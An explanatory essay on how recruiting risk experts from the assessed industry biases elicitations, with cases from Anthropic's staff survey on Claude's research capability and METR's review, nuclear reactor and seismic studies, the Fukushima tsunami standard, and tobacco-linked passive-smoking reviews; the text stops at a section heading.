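# Selection effects when risk experts are recruited from the industry being assessed

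## How an expert panel is drawn and where bias can enter

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges. Regulators and companies use it for events too rare or too new to have produced useful data, such as a reactor meltdown or an accident with an advanced AI system. Many of the people who best understand such technologies work for the organisations that make or run them. An estimate of the danger can therefore depend heavily on which experts the organiser asks and which of them agree to answer.

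In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher there. A yes would have brought further obligations under the company's safety policy, because a model that can do AI research unaided might speed up AI development faster than anyone can assess the risks. The model had passed most of the automated tests, so they could no longer settle the question, and Anthropic surveyed sixteen members of its technical staff instead. It asked whether, with three months of work on the surrounding tools, the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level colleague. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a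 yes, so the company contacted all five. It concluded that each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of sixteen.

The most detailed outside criticism is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", meaning anything under 50%, so a respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance ticked the same box. One of the five had never directly withdrawn the original answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in the first version of its review, then dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic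 to correct the wording. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any risky field of science.

Two months later the company ran a similar survey on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Of eighteen participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher and four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level within three months. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would lower those numbers, as they had before, but did not hold any. The first-round answers for the two models look similar, and the "none" in the earlier report came from the follow-up conversations.

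All of these participants were insiders, meaning people currently or recently employed by an organisation whose activity the elicitation assesses. An outsider is an expert on the same risk with no employment or funding tie to those organisations. The sampling frame is the list or rule from which the organiser draws invitees.

### The filters, in order

Selection begins before a panel is recruited, when people decide where to work. Job-seekers choose employers partly by what they think of the product, so an engineer who regards reactors as unacceptably dangerous is unlikely to apply to a nuclear utility. The direction of the effect is harder to guess with AI, because some people may join a company to make a technology they fear safer. Selection continues after hiring, because someone who comes to think the work reckless may resign, and the workforce then loses a person who would have given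 a high risk estimate. This is one reason to count recent employees as insiders, since a panel of current staff would miss those who left over the risk.

The organiser's first choice is the sampling frame. Anthropic's earlier surveys drew on power users, the staff who use its models most heavily. For Opus 4.6, it also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, reasoning that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use a model have little basis for judging it. Respondents in this broader group estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic noted that these figures were lower than those from the power users. The change in sampling frame is the most likely reason, since the newer model was, if anything, more capable, which should have raised the estimates.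 The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody gave both groups the same survey at the same time.

Many elicitations list candidates for the panel by reputation. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed research on how to run panels and reported no correlation between credentials or peer recommendation and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. Choosing by reputation can also exclude knowledgeable people whom nobody thought to name. Where no staff list is available, an organiser may have to use referral sampling, in which participants name further participants. This over-represents well-connected people unless the analyst weights for it.

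Bias can also enter when people decide whether to accept an invitation. A study of programmers' productivity shows this, although it was not about risk. In early 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers to work through tasks on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first round, recruitment was harder. More people declined because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the study lost people with high expectations of AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. In the new data, AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both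 uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR judged that the true speed-up was probably larger, and treated its figures as only very weak evidence of the size.

The final filter is the limit on what participants can say. A contract can forbid employees to reveal the facts behind an estimate, and employees who expect a manager to read their answers may soften them. Outside reviewers can face the same obstacle. METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact METR's review and, during the arrangement's pilot stage, veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review was published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

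Mild sorting at each stage compounds. Suppose half of the people qualified to judge a risk put it at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. Suppose also that the worried half are four-fifths as likely as the others to pass each of the first four filters: entering the industry, staying in it, appearing on the list and accepting. After those filters, 41 worried people remain for every 100 of the others, and the panel's average has fallen to 7.2%, although no single stage looks badly skewed and everyone has answered honestly. Filters can also partly offset each other. Worried people might be less likely to enter an industry, but those who do might be the most willing to talk to a researcher about its dangers.

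Whether a filter distorts the result depends on whom the organiser wants to describe. Hiring and resignation are sources of error if the aim is to learn what qualified people in general think. They do not distort a study of what a company's staff think, because they determine who the staff are.

### Three effects that can produce the same number

Suppose a panel of insiders puts the chance of a serious accident at 5%, and a panel of outsiders puts it at 11%. The affiliation gap, which is the difference between insiders' and outsiders' answers to the same question, is six percentage points in this case, but the gap alone is not enough to identify its cause.

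The insiders' 5% estimate may reflect a selection effect, a shift in a panel's answers caused by who ends up on it. In that case, the insiders thought 5% before they applied for the job and would still think it in any other. The estimate may also reflect an incentive effect, in which pay, career or loyalty changes a person's belief or stated answer once they are in the job. Where it acts on belief, an employee arrives thinking 11%, spends some years reading ambiguous evidence in the company's favour, and sincerely comes to think 5%. There may also be a disclosure effect, in which the employee still thinks 11% but says 5%. Pay and loyalty can cause that too, as can a confidentiality clause or a leading question.

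Elicitation manuals have an older term for much of this, "motivational bias". Meyer and Booker's *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1990), a guide that Los Alamos National Laboratory prepared for the US nuclear regulator, uses it for cases in which the elicitation process alters what experts report of their own thinking. One form is impression management, in which people give the answer that will win approval from the questioner, their employer or society in the abstract. Meyer and Booker contrast motivational bias with cognitive bias, in which mental shortcuts produce judgements that break the rules of logic or statistics, such as probabilities that should add up to one but don't. They also count wishful thinking as a motivational bias. It is strongest when people stand to gain from their answers, so they also call it conflict of interest. Wishful thinking fits the definition awkwardly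 because it can affect what experts believe as well as what they report. A hopeful manager, for example, may sincerely believe an optimistic forecast.

Meyer and Booker had seen wishful thinking in only a few of their own projects, where managers had to predict whether their work would meet its deadlines. This is weak reassurance about insider panels, because optimism about a deadline becomes clear when the deadline is missed. In most elicitations, as Meyer and Booker concede in their manual, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can measure how far an expert's answer is from it.

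The Anthropic survey had several features that could produce a disclosure effect. Staff read at the start that it was a main input to the company's decision on the safety threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional or social pressure, in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. METR thought that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. One would expect the same revised answers whether the five had misread the question or had sensed which answer was welcome.

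Telling the effects apart requires observing the same people under different conditions. A disclosure effect should shrink when people can answer anonymously to someone other than their employer. This is one argument for having a third party survey or interview Anthropic's staff, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes. Anonymity would not change sincere beliefs that the job has shaped. Those might gradually revert after the person leaves, while beliefs the person held before joining should survive a change of employer.

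Like pay, shared knowledge can lead one employer's staff to answer differently from another's, so an affiliation gap can arise without an apparent financial stake. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that the tools had doubled it as of March 2026, but METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup. METR tentatively suggested that its staff had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it actually does.

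### How much refusals can move an average

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who decline would have answered differently from those who accept. Its size follows from a short formula. Give everyone on the list an answer y and a probability p of accepting the invitation. When the list is long, the average among those who accept comes out close to the average of y weighted by p, that is, Σpy / Σp. Subtracting the true average ȳ leaves Σp(y − ȳ) / Σp, and dividing top and bottom by the number of people on the list gives

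bias of the mean = Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here p̄ is the mean probability of accepting, and Cov(p, y) is the covariance, which is the product of each person's deviations from the mean of p and the mean of y, averaged over the whole list. If willingness to take part is unrelated to the answer, the covariance is zero and even a very low response rate causes no systematic error. In METR's experiment, the people with the largest speed-ups were the least willing to take part, so the covariance was negative and the estimated speed-up was too small.

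Suppose half of a company's staff put a risk at 2% and half at 20%, so the true mean is 11%. The first half accept invitations at a rate of 10% and the second at 20%, perhaps because they are eager to be heard. If 500 people in each half are invited, 50 accept from the first and 100 from the second, and the observed mean is (50 × 2 + 100 × 20) / 150 = 14%. In the formula, p̄ is 0.15. The product of the deviations is (0.10 − 0.15) × (2 − 11) = 0.45 for each person in the first half and (0.20 − 0.15) × (20 − 11) = 0.45 for each person in the second, so the covariance is 0.45. Dividing by p̄ gives 0.45 / 0.15 = 3, the difference in percentage points between the observed and true means.

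Inviting more people does not help, because the number invited does not appear in the formula. A larger sample can even make matters worse by making the wrong figure more precise. If the organiser invites 100 people and 15 accept, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 18%, which still includes the true 11%. With 10,000 invitations and 1,500 acceptances, the interval narrows to between 13.6% and 14.4%, and a reader would feel justified in ruling out the true figure.

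Pressing reluctant people to respond may not fix the problem either. The US National Academies warned in a report on survey nonresponse that extraordinary efforts to win over a reluctant population may increase the bias of some estimates. Suppose a round of reminders at the same company raises acceptance from 10% to 12% in the first half and from 20% to 36% in the second. The overall response rate rises from 15% to 24%, but the bias also grows, as the observed mean moves from 14% to 15.5%.

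With a real panel, the analyst cannot calculate the covariance because it depends on the unknown answers of people who did not respond. Partial remedies include reweighting the respondents to match the known make-up of the staff, and calculating worst-case bounds by assuming that everyone who declined would have given the most extreme answers. These remedies all rely on assumptions about the missing people or leave a wide range of possible values.

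### Representative and accurate

Now suppose every employee of that company answers honestly and in full. The result, 11%, exactly reflects what the staff think, but the risk itself might still be 1% or 40%. If it were 15%, the biased survey's 14% would be closer to the truth. A panel can misreport what experts believe, or it can accurately report beliefs that are wrong. Critics of insider panels often treat these two problems as one.

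The second failure is plausible for rare disasters. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviewed how well calibrated experts are, meaning whether events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. US weather forecasters, who have ample data and can check their forecasts against the next day's weather, are well calibrated. Experience is not enough without attention to results. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands in a working week, but they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people did. Judgement tends to go wrong where background data and feedback are scarce, and engineers in an industry that has never had its worst accident have very little of either. The paper also examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public on the likelihood of hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

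Each standard calls for a different kind of panel. To represent the opinion of a workforce, an organiser needs a complete list of staff, a large sample and few people who decline because of the answer they would give. Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve people are enough for a good estimate of a quantity, and that each person beyond twelve adds very little. By that measure, Anthropic's sixteen people were more than enough for an estimate, but they were a small sample of a large company's staff, and METR counted the sample size as a minor weakness. But Hanea and colleagues stress that a small panel needs diverse knowledge and backgrounds, because averaging improves an estimate when people make different mistakes. People who have all passed through the same filters may share a mistake, which averaging cannot remove.

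There are roughly four views on panels of industry insiders. The first is that insiders are indispensable because only the people who work with a technology know how it fails. The second, held by critics with the tobacco industry in mind, is that insiders understate danger when their livelihoods depend on the product. The third is that staff at AI companies overstate the danger, either because the companies attract worried people or because talk of a fearsome technology flatters those who build it. The fourth is that tested skill matters more than employer. Supporters of this view would score every expert on test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, then give the high scorers more say, a method known as performance weighting.

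## The case for relying on insiders, and how nuclear power tested it

The best argument for an insider panel is that an operating plant differs from its design drawings. Valves begin to stick, crews find shortcuts through tests, and a near miss may lead to a repair but no written record. Outsiders who work from the design documents miss all of this, so even a careful assessment will not describe the plant as it actually runs.

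A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how much can depend on such knowledge. In March 1975, workers there were checking for air leaks around electrical cables by holding a candle to the gaps and watching the flame. The flame ignited the foam sealant, and the fire spread along the cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. A reader of the design documents would not have learned about the candles, but the workers knew about them, and small fires had started the same way before. The people who knew had kept using candles, however, which shows a limit of the argument for relying on insiders.

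Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, list three advantages that an expert might have over other people: private information, an understanding of what causes the outcome, and a general talent for forecasting. They doubt that private information helps with the probability of a major accident, because data and feedback are scarce. Experts may even do harm by giving narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate, because they believe their knowledge is useful. Rae and Alexander have more confidence in experts on local, well-understood mechanisms. For example, an engineer who is a good judge of whether a pipe will hold a certain pressure may still be a poor judge of how often the plant will melt down.

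These doubts concern the probability of an accident. They apply much less to the list of what can go wrong, since a worker's report about a candle is valuable even if the worker has no idea how often the candle will start a fire.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first full attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident came from within the nuclear establishment. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, sponsored the work, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory role in 1975 and published the final report that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

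The team studied two plants in detail. It started from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and worked out what would follow if each safety system then worked or failed. It multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that accident. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 demands, the two happen together once in 100,000 years. The team took some failure rates from operating records and others from engineers' judgement. Adding up the paths that led to a core meltdown gave an estimate of about one meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

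Errors multiply in the same way. If both figures in the example are ten times too low, the result is a hundred times too low. The multiplication is also wrong if one event, such as a cable fire, can disable several systems at once.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study. Its seven members included Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist known as a critic of nuclear policy. They found the study overconfident, with error bounds that were "greatly understated", but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

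The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open, the reactor lost coolant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on, so its engineers had been worried about the right kind of accident. Yet the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to warn its customers. Some insiders therefore had the kind of knowledge described in the private-knowledge argument, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

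Operating experience provides a rough test of the 20,000-year figure. By the end of 2010 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,000 years, for which the figure implies 0.7 meltdowns. By March 2011 there had been three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and three cores had melted at Fukushima alone. The comparison is unfair to the study, which covered two American plants and not the very different Soviet design at Chernobyl. Even so, it gives little support to narrow error bounds.

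### What critics changed in NUREG-1150

The NRC's successor study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Three groups reviewed the draft after it came out in February 1987. Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis group, led a review of how the study handled uncertainty. William Kastenberg, a professor of engineering, chaired a panel of 14, and the American Nuclear Society, the profession's own association, set up the third group. According to the NRC's *Briefing on Peer Review and Interim Use of NUREG-1150* (1988), the staff responded with a "complete overhaul" of how they questioned experts. They wanted to record the reasons behind each opinion and make sure the results covered the entire range of opinion. The revised report would also give means, medians and uncertainty ranges, an area where the staff admitted the draft had fallen short.

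*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the new process as an answer to both the Lewis and the Kouts criticisms. The NRC put the most important questions to experts from across the nuclear risk-assessment community, while the project's own staff judged other important questions. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list the method's principles, including choosing experts for diversity of opinion and training them to avoid common biases. The project team looked for people with experience in universities, consulting firms, laboratories, utilities and government agencies. The experts therefore had a range of employers, but probably few lacked ties to the industry, because hardly anyone outside it studied how molten fuel behaves.

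The critics had made the regulator widen the range of opinion and write down the reasoning. The staff's list of changes included no limit on experts with industry ties. By November 1988 the American Nuclear Society's reviewers had become "cautiously optimistic", and the staff presented this to the commissioners as a good sign. Approval from the profession's own association is weaker evidence than approval from a neutral body. The NRC's *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* describes a further committee, made up of American and foreign reactor safety experts, that began work in June 1989. The final risk report followed in December 1990.

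The revision also supported the point about imaginary plants. Utilities had modified some of the five plants in response to the draft's findings, so the team had to recalculate how often a core would suffer damage. Less than two years after publication, the draft was out of date for those plants, and the utilities were the ones who knew what had changed. The NRC relied on utilities even more directly in its wider programme, asking each one to examine its own plant for weaknesses. It planned to use NUREG-1150 as guidance for both the utilities and the staff who would check their work.

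Later panels could rely heavily on insiders. *Expert Panel Report on Proactive Materials Degradation Assessment* (Andresen, Ford and colleagues, 2007) advised the NRC on how reactor materials might deteriorate. Of the eight panel members, two were current or retired General Electric staff, and three others came from EPRI and the reactor builders AREVA and Atomic Energy of Canada. The remaining three were a Swedish regulator, a Japanese academic and a consultant. By the definition used here, at least five were insiders. They were well suited to the question because it concerned how particular metals behave in particular conditions, which the companies that made the parts had studied for decades.

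### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States for sponsors with different interests. This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers. Large earthquakes are so rare in the region that any estimate depends on judgement. Sobel explains in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that the NRC commissioned one study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, and recommended that the industry carry out its own, partly to obtain a "coordinated utility position". EPRI ran the industry study.

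| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The NRC | A consortium of nuclear utilities |
| Plant sites | 69 | 56 |
| Judges of where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 individual experts | Six teams of earth scientists |
| Judges of how hard the ground would shake | Five experts, who used many models between them | A few people at one consulting firm, who weighted three models |

Both studies produced hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Each study calculated a mean and a median from a spread of possible curves. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues report in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the means differed significantly at most sites, but that the medians differed much less and were generally within a factor of two of each other. Livermore's means were higher, so the study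 that the utilities paid for appeared to have found less danger.

The difference between a mean and a median matters here because hazard estimates range over many powers of ten. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times higher. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been only a fifth lower than the median. One unusually worried expert can therefore raise the mean far more than one unusually relaxed expert can lower it.

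Wide uncertainty has the same effect even when nobody is an outlier. Livermore's results roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability has a bell-shaped spread. For such a distribution,

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean is 1.6 times the median when σ is 1, and 7.4 times the median when σ is 2. Less certain experts thus produce a higher mean without changing their best estimates. Sobel's tables show how large the effect can be. For the Arkansas plant, the mean probability is 2.4 times the median for mild shaking of 50 cm/s² and ten times the median for violent shaking of 1,000 cm/s². These are the revised figures, calculated after Livermore had reduced the uncertainty.

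Several things could have caused the gap between the two studies, most obviously the choice of panel. But some experts took part in both studies, and their answers about earthquakes overlapped a good deal. The studies differed more on ground motion. DOE (1992), the US Department of Energy's guidance on using the two studies, found that Livermore had used more models and covered a much larger range of opinion than EPRI had. This is a kind of selection effect, since including fewer views narrows the spread of estimates and so lowers the mean. It can occur even if no one slanted an answer in the utilities' favour.

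One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts influenced the results so much that analysts reported them with and without that expert's input. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) did this for its Savannah River site in South Carolina. Budnitz and colleagues warn that when all experts have equal weight, one indefensibly high answer can outweigh everyone else's, as had happened in some studies, and produce a group result that nobody believes, including the expert who gave that answer.

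The clearest evidence comes from what happened when Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. In the first round, the earthquake experts had filled in questionnaires about the two constants in a standard formula,

log₁₀ N = a − bm

where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. They also had to say how uncertain they were about a and b. Suppose an expert chooses a = 3 and b = 1, which gives one magnitude 7 earthquake in 10,000 years, but thinks that b could be as low as 0.8. If a stays the same, the lower b makes such an earthquake 25 times more frequent. It also makes magnitude 4 earthquakes six times more frequent, which the historical record may well rule out. An expert who really believed in the lower b would reduce a to 2.2 to keep the smaller earthquakes at their known rate, and magnitude 7 earthquakes would then be only four times more frequent. Unless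 the form links the two constants, it can record far more uncertainty about large earthquakes than the expert feels.

In the second round, interviewers met each expert, showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes, and asked directly how often earthquakes of two magnitudes would occur. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but every expert's uncertainty shrank. Livermore also collected new answers on ground motion. The mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30 at a shaking level of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The new answers about earthquakes accounted for a factor of about five, and those about ground motion for a factor of between one and ten, depending on the site. Livermore got the same hazard whether it merged the ground-motion answers into one model or ran each expert's model separately.

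Much of the gap with the utilities' study disappeared when the regulator's own experts answered a better question, although *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update* still describes the remaining differences as substantial. An outsider who had seen only the two original means might have wrongly blamed the utilities' money for the whole gap.

Livermore's second round has one advantage over Anthropic's follow-up conversations, which involved only the people whose answers implied more risk. In Livermore's round, even experts with moderate views revised their answers. But the interviewers began by explaining what had been wrong with the earlier answers, so the experts could tell that narrower ranges would be welcome. New research on ground motion had also appeared between the rounds. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of the original gap came from the panel, the outlier and the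 method. Budnitz and colleagues say that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged, and they chose to write better rules instead of investigating what had gone wrong.

### Separating evaluators from advocates

Those rules came from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Budnitz chaired. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set it up in 1993, and it reported in 1997. One of its seven members managed the geosciences department of a utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, so insiders helped write the rules as well as pay for them. The committee concluded that studies differed mainly because of their procedures, not their science.

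Its main remedy was to separate experts' roles. A proponent argues for a model. An evaluator weighs all the credible models, including those of rivals, against the data. An integrator describes the range of views that the whole informed technical community would hold. The same person may play more than one role during a study, but everyone must know which one that person is playing at any time. A utility engineer can therefore explain why the industry favours a certain model without deciding how much weight it deserves.

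At the most elaborate of the committee's four levels of study, a small team leads a formal panel and takes responsibility for the result. The panel first examines the data and the competing methods together, since many disagreements turn out to be misunderstandings. Each member then gives a personal estimate, with its uncertainty, and afterwards estimates what the wider community would conclude if it had the same information. An expert can thus say "my figure is lower than most people's would be" without giving up the figure. In a trial workshop, members disagreed about which single ground-motion model was best but gave very similar weights to the full set of models. This is evidence that the procedure helps people agree on a summary of opinion, but not that the summary is accurate.

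The committee preferred to give experts equal weight, but only if they were equally credible, drew on the same information to the same degree, and were an unbiased sample of the wider community. The last condition matters because a small panel can give a rare view too much weight. The committee gave the example of a panel member who was certain that the most destructive class of earthquake could occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view a weight of 1/5, but the committee argued that it should get 1/100 if only one specialist in a hundred would agree.

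The rule is reasonable for that case, but in practice it mostly affects people who see more danger. The committee advised teams not to spend time reducing an expert's weight if doing so would barely change the final answer. Because an unusually low estimate has little effect on a mean, teams have reason to challenge mainly the unusually high ones, which change it a great deal. As a safeguard, Budnitz and colleagues required that outliers get every chance to defend their view, and fail to support it with solid data or reasoning, before their weight is reduced. But the team and the other panel members judge whether an outlier has failed. If all of them have passed through the same filters, they may mistake an early warning for an eccentric opinion.

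The committee's advice on recruitment has a similar gap. It recommended a formal nomination process and a panel with a broad range of technical views and organisations. It offered as a model the criteria for a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Members had to have relevant expertise, be willing to stop acting as advocates, and be able to explain their reasoning. A member could lose the seat by championing one theory to the exclusion of all others, by failing to prepare, or by being hostile to colleagues. These criteria cover skill and conduct but not a member's employer. They would exclude someone who argues openly for an industry position, but they might miss someone who sincerely and politely shares it.

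The approach did end the rivalry between the two American studies. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC spent four years on a joint model to replace the ones that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. The project followed a SSHAC procedure. A single model is easier for a regulator to use, but the regulator can no longer make the comparison that exposed the faults in the earlier modelling.

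### The committee behind the tsunami standard

Japan is the hardest case for anyone who would rely on insiders. In February 2002, a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a standard method for calculating the highest tsunami to expect at a nuclear plant. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission found that 17 of the subcommittee's 30 members and secretaries came from the industry, 13 of them from electric utilities, three from the utilities' research institute and one from a utility's affiliate. The utilities had also paid for the research behind the method and for the society's deliberations.

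Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied the method to its Fukushima Daiichi plant and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The method started from well-recorded historical tsunamis, and there was no record of a very large one originating directly off Fukushima. In July 2002, however, a government earthquake research body concluded that the kind of earthquake that causes great tsunamis could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including that stretch. In 2008 TEPCO modelled such an earthquake and calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level.

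TEPCO's managers decided not to build new defences immediately and asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

A committee without an industry majority might have chosen the same method. Leading academic specialists on tsunamis also served on the subcommittee and accepted its approach, and the government body's warning came out only after the standard did. The case against the arrangement is stronger for the years that followed. By 2008 the operator had reason to doubt the 5.7-metre figure. It gained time by referring the question to a committee in which companies that would have to pay for higher sea walls had held most of the seats.

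The insiders also had private knowledge of the danger. TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave height close to the real one three years in advance, though their regulator did not have the figure for most of that time. Outsiders without access to TEPCO's calculation could have run it themselves, because the government body had published its assessment. The insiders had the answer earlier, but they also had a reason to hope it was wrong.

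### What plant knowledge is good for

The history of nuclear power supports relying on insiders for knowledge of how a plant can fail. The Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and human error as risks before the Three Mile Island accident, and the NUREG-1150 team needed to know what utilities had changed in order to analyse the plants as they stood. The NRC still recruits experts for their practical knowledge of plants. For a study of the portable pumps and generators that American plants use as back-up in emergencies, it assembled six experts whose fields included typical maintenance practices and human error analysis. They estimated how likely crews were to make mistakes in a few defined tasks, and having watched crews at work helps with such estimates.

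The support for relying on insiders is much weaker when they estimate the overall probability of a disaster. Nuclear insiders' most consistent fault was overconfidence in these estimates. The Lewis group could not determine whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low, and the Livermore experts' mean could fall by a factor of 30 while their preferred values hardly changed.

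The private-knowledge argument therefore supports requiring insiders to give evidence, with their records and calculations open to others, but it does little to justify letting them choose the method or set the final number. Some of their advantage is also temporary. In 1988 the NRC staff wanted future studies to draw on a shared database of equipment failures, and once a fault is in such a database, an outsider can count it as well as anyone. Knowledge that a company has not written down or has chosen not to pass on would remain private, and a seat on a panel does not oblige anyone to reveal it.

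## The case that insiders understate the danger: tobacco

The nuclear experts appear to have believed their own estimates. People who distrust insider panels usually point instead to tobacco companies, which disputed for decades that their product was killing people.

The argument is that a panel drawn from a tobacco company leans towards "safe" even if nobody on it lies. Hiring and resignation leave the company mostly with people who find its product acceptable, and the company chooses which of them to send when a committee asks for an expert. Lisa Bero, a health researcher who has studied the tobacco companies' internal papers, gives a general version of the argument in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. She expects any interest group to select and interpret evidence to suit its policy position. That includes public health groups, which are likely to emphasise harm, but companies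 can usually afford to do it on a much larger scale.

### The reviews of passive smoking

Passive smoking means breathing second-hand smoke, the smoke from other people's cigarettes. Studies began to link it to lung cancer in 1981, and by 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that it causes disease. Reviewers who summarised this research still disagreed about what it showed.

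In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero, both at the University of California, published a study of these reviews in the medical journal *JAMA*. Writing a review requires judging what a body of evidence shows, which is close to what an expert on a panel does. Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. They predicted that the reviews finding no harm would be of poor quality, would come from symposium proceedings without peer review, and would have authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

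Only the prediction about ties held up. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* gives the shares, from which the numbers of reviews follow:

| | Concluded not harmful | Concluded harmful | Share concluding not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Other authors | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 (14.5) for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 (0.15) for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year of publication, the ratio was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5.

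The BMJ item reported this as "88 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%). The interval is so wide because only two reviews by authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was harmful. If there had been four, the unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 44. The effect is large even at the bottom of the interval, where an odds ratio of 16.4 would mean that about 72% of reviews by authors with ties found no harm, compared with 13% of those by other authors.

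The control for quality is weak. The odds ratio for the quality score was 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether better reviews reached different conclusions. It does show that allowing for quality and the other factors barely changes the result for industry ties. An organiser therefore can't rely on checking the standard of each expert's work to remove bias, because a review can score well on method and still reach the conclusion its sponsor wanted.

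Ties to the industry also distorted the apparent balance of opinion. Of all 106 reviews, 37% found no harm, almost three times the share among reviews by authors without ties. Few readers could have corrected for this, since three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

We cannot tell from these figures how much of the gap is a selection effect. Bero calls the key factor affiliation in one place and sponsorship in another, but an author could have an old tie to a company without being paid for that particular review. The companies' internal papers contain more evidence about the causes.

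### How the companies recruited outside scientists

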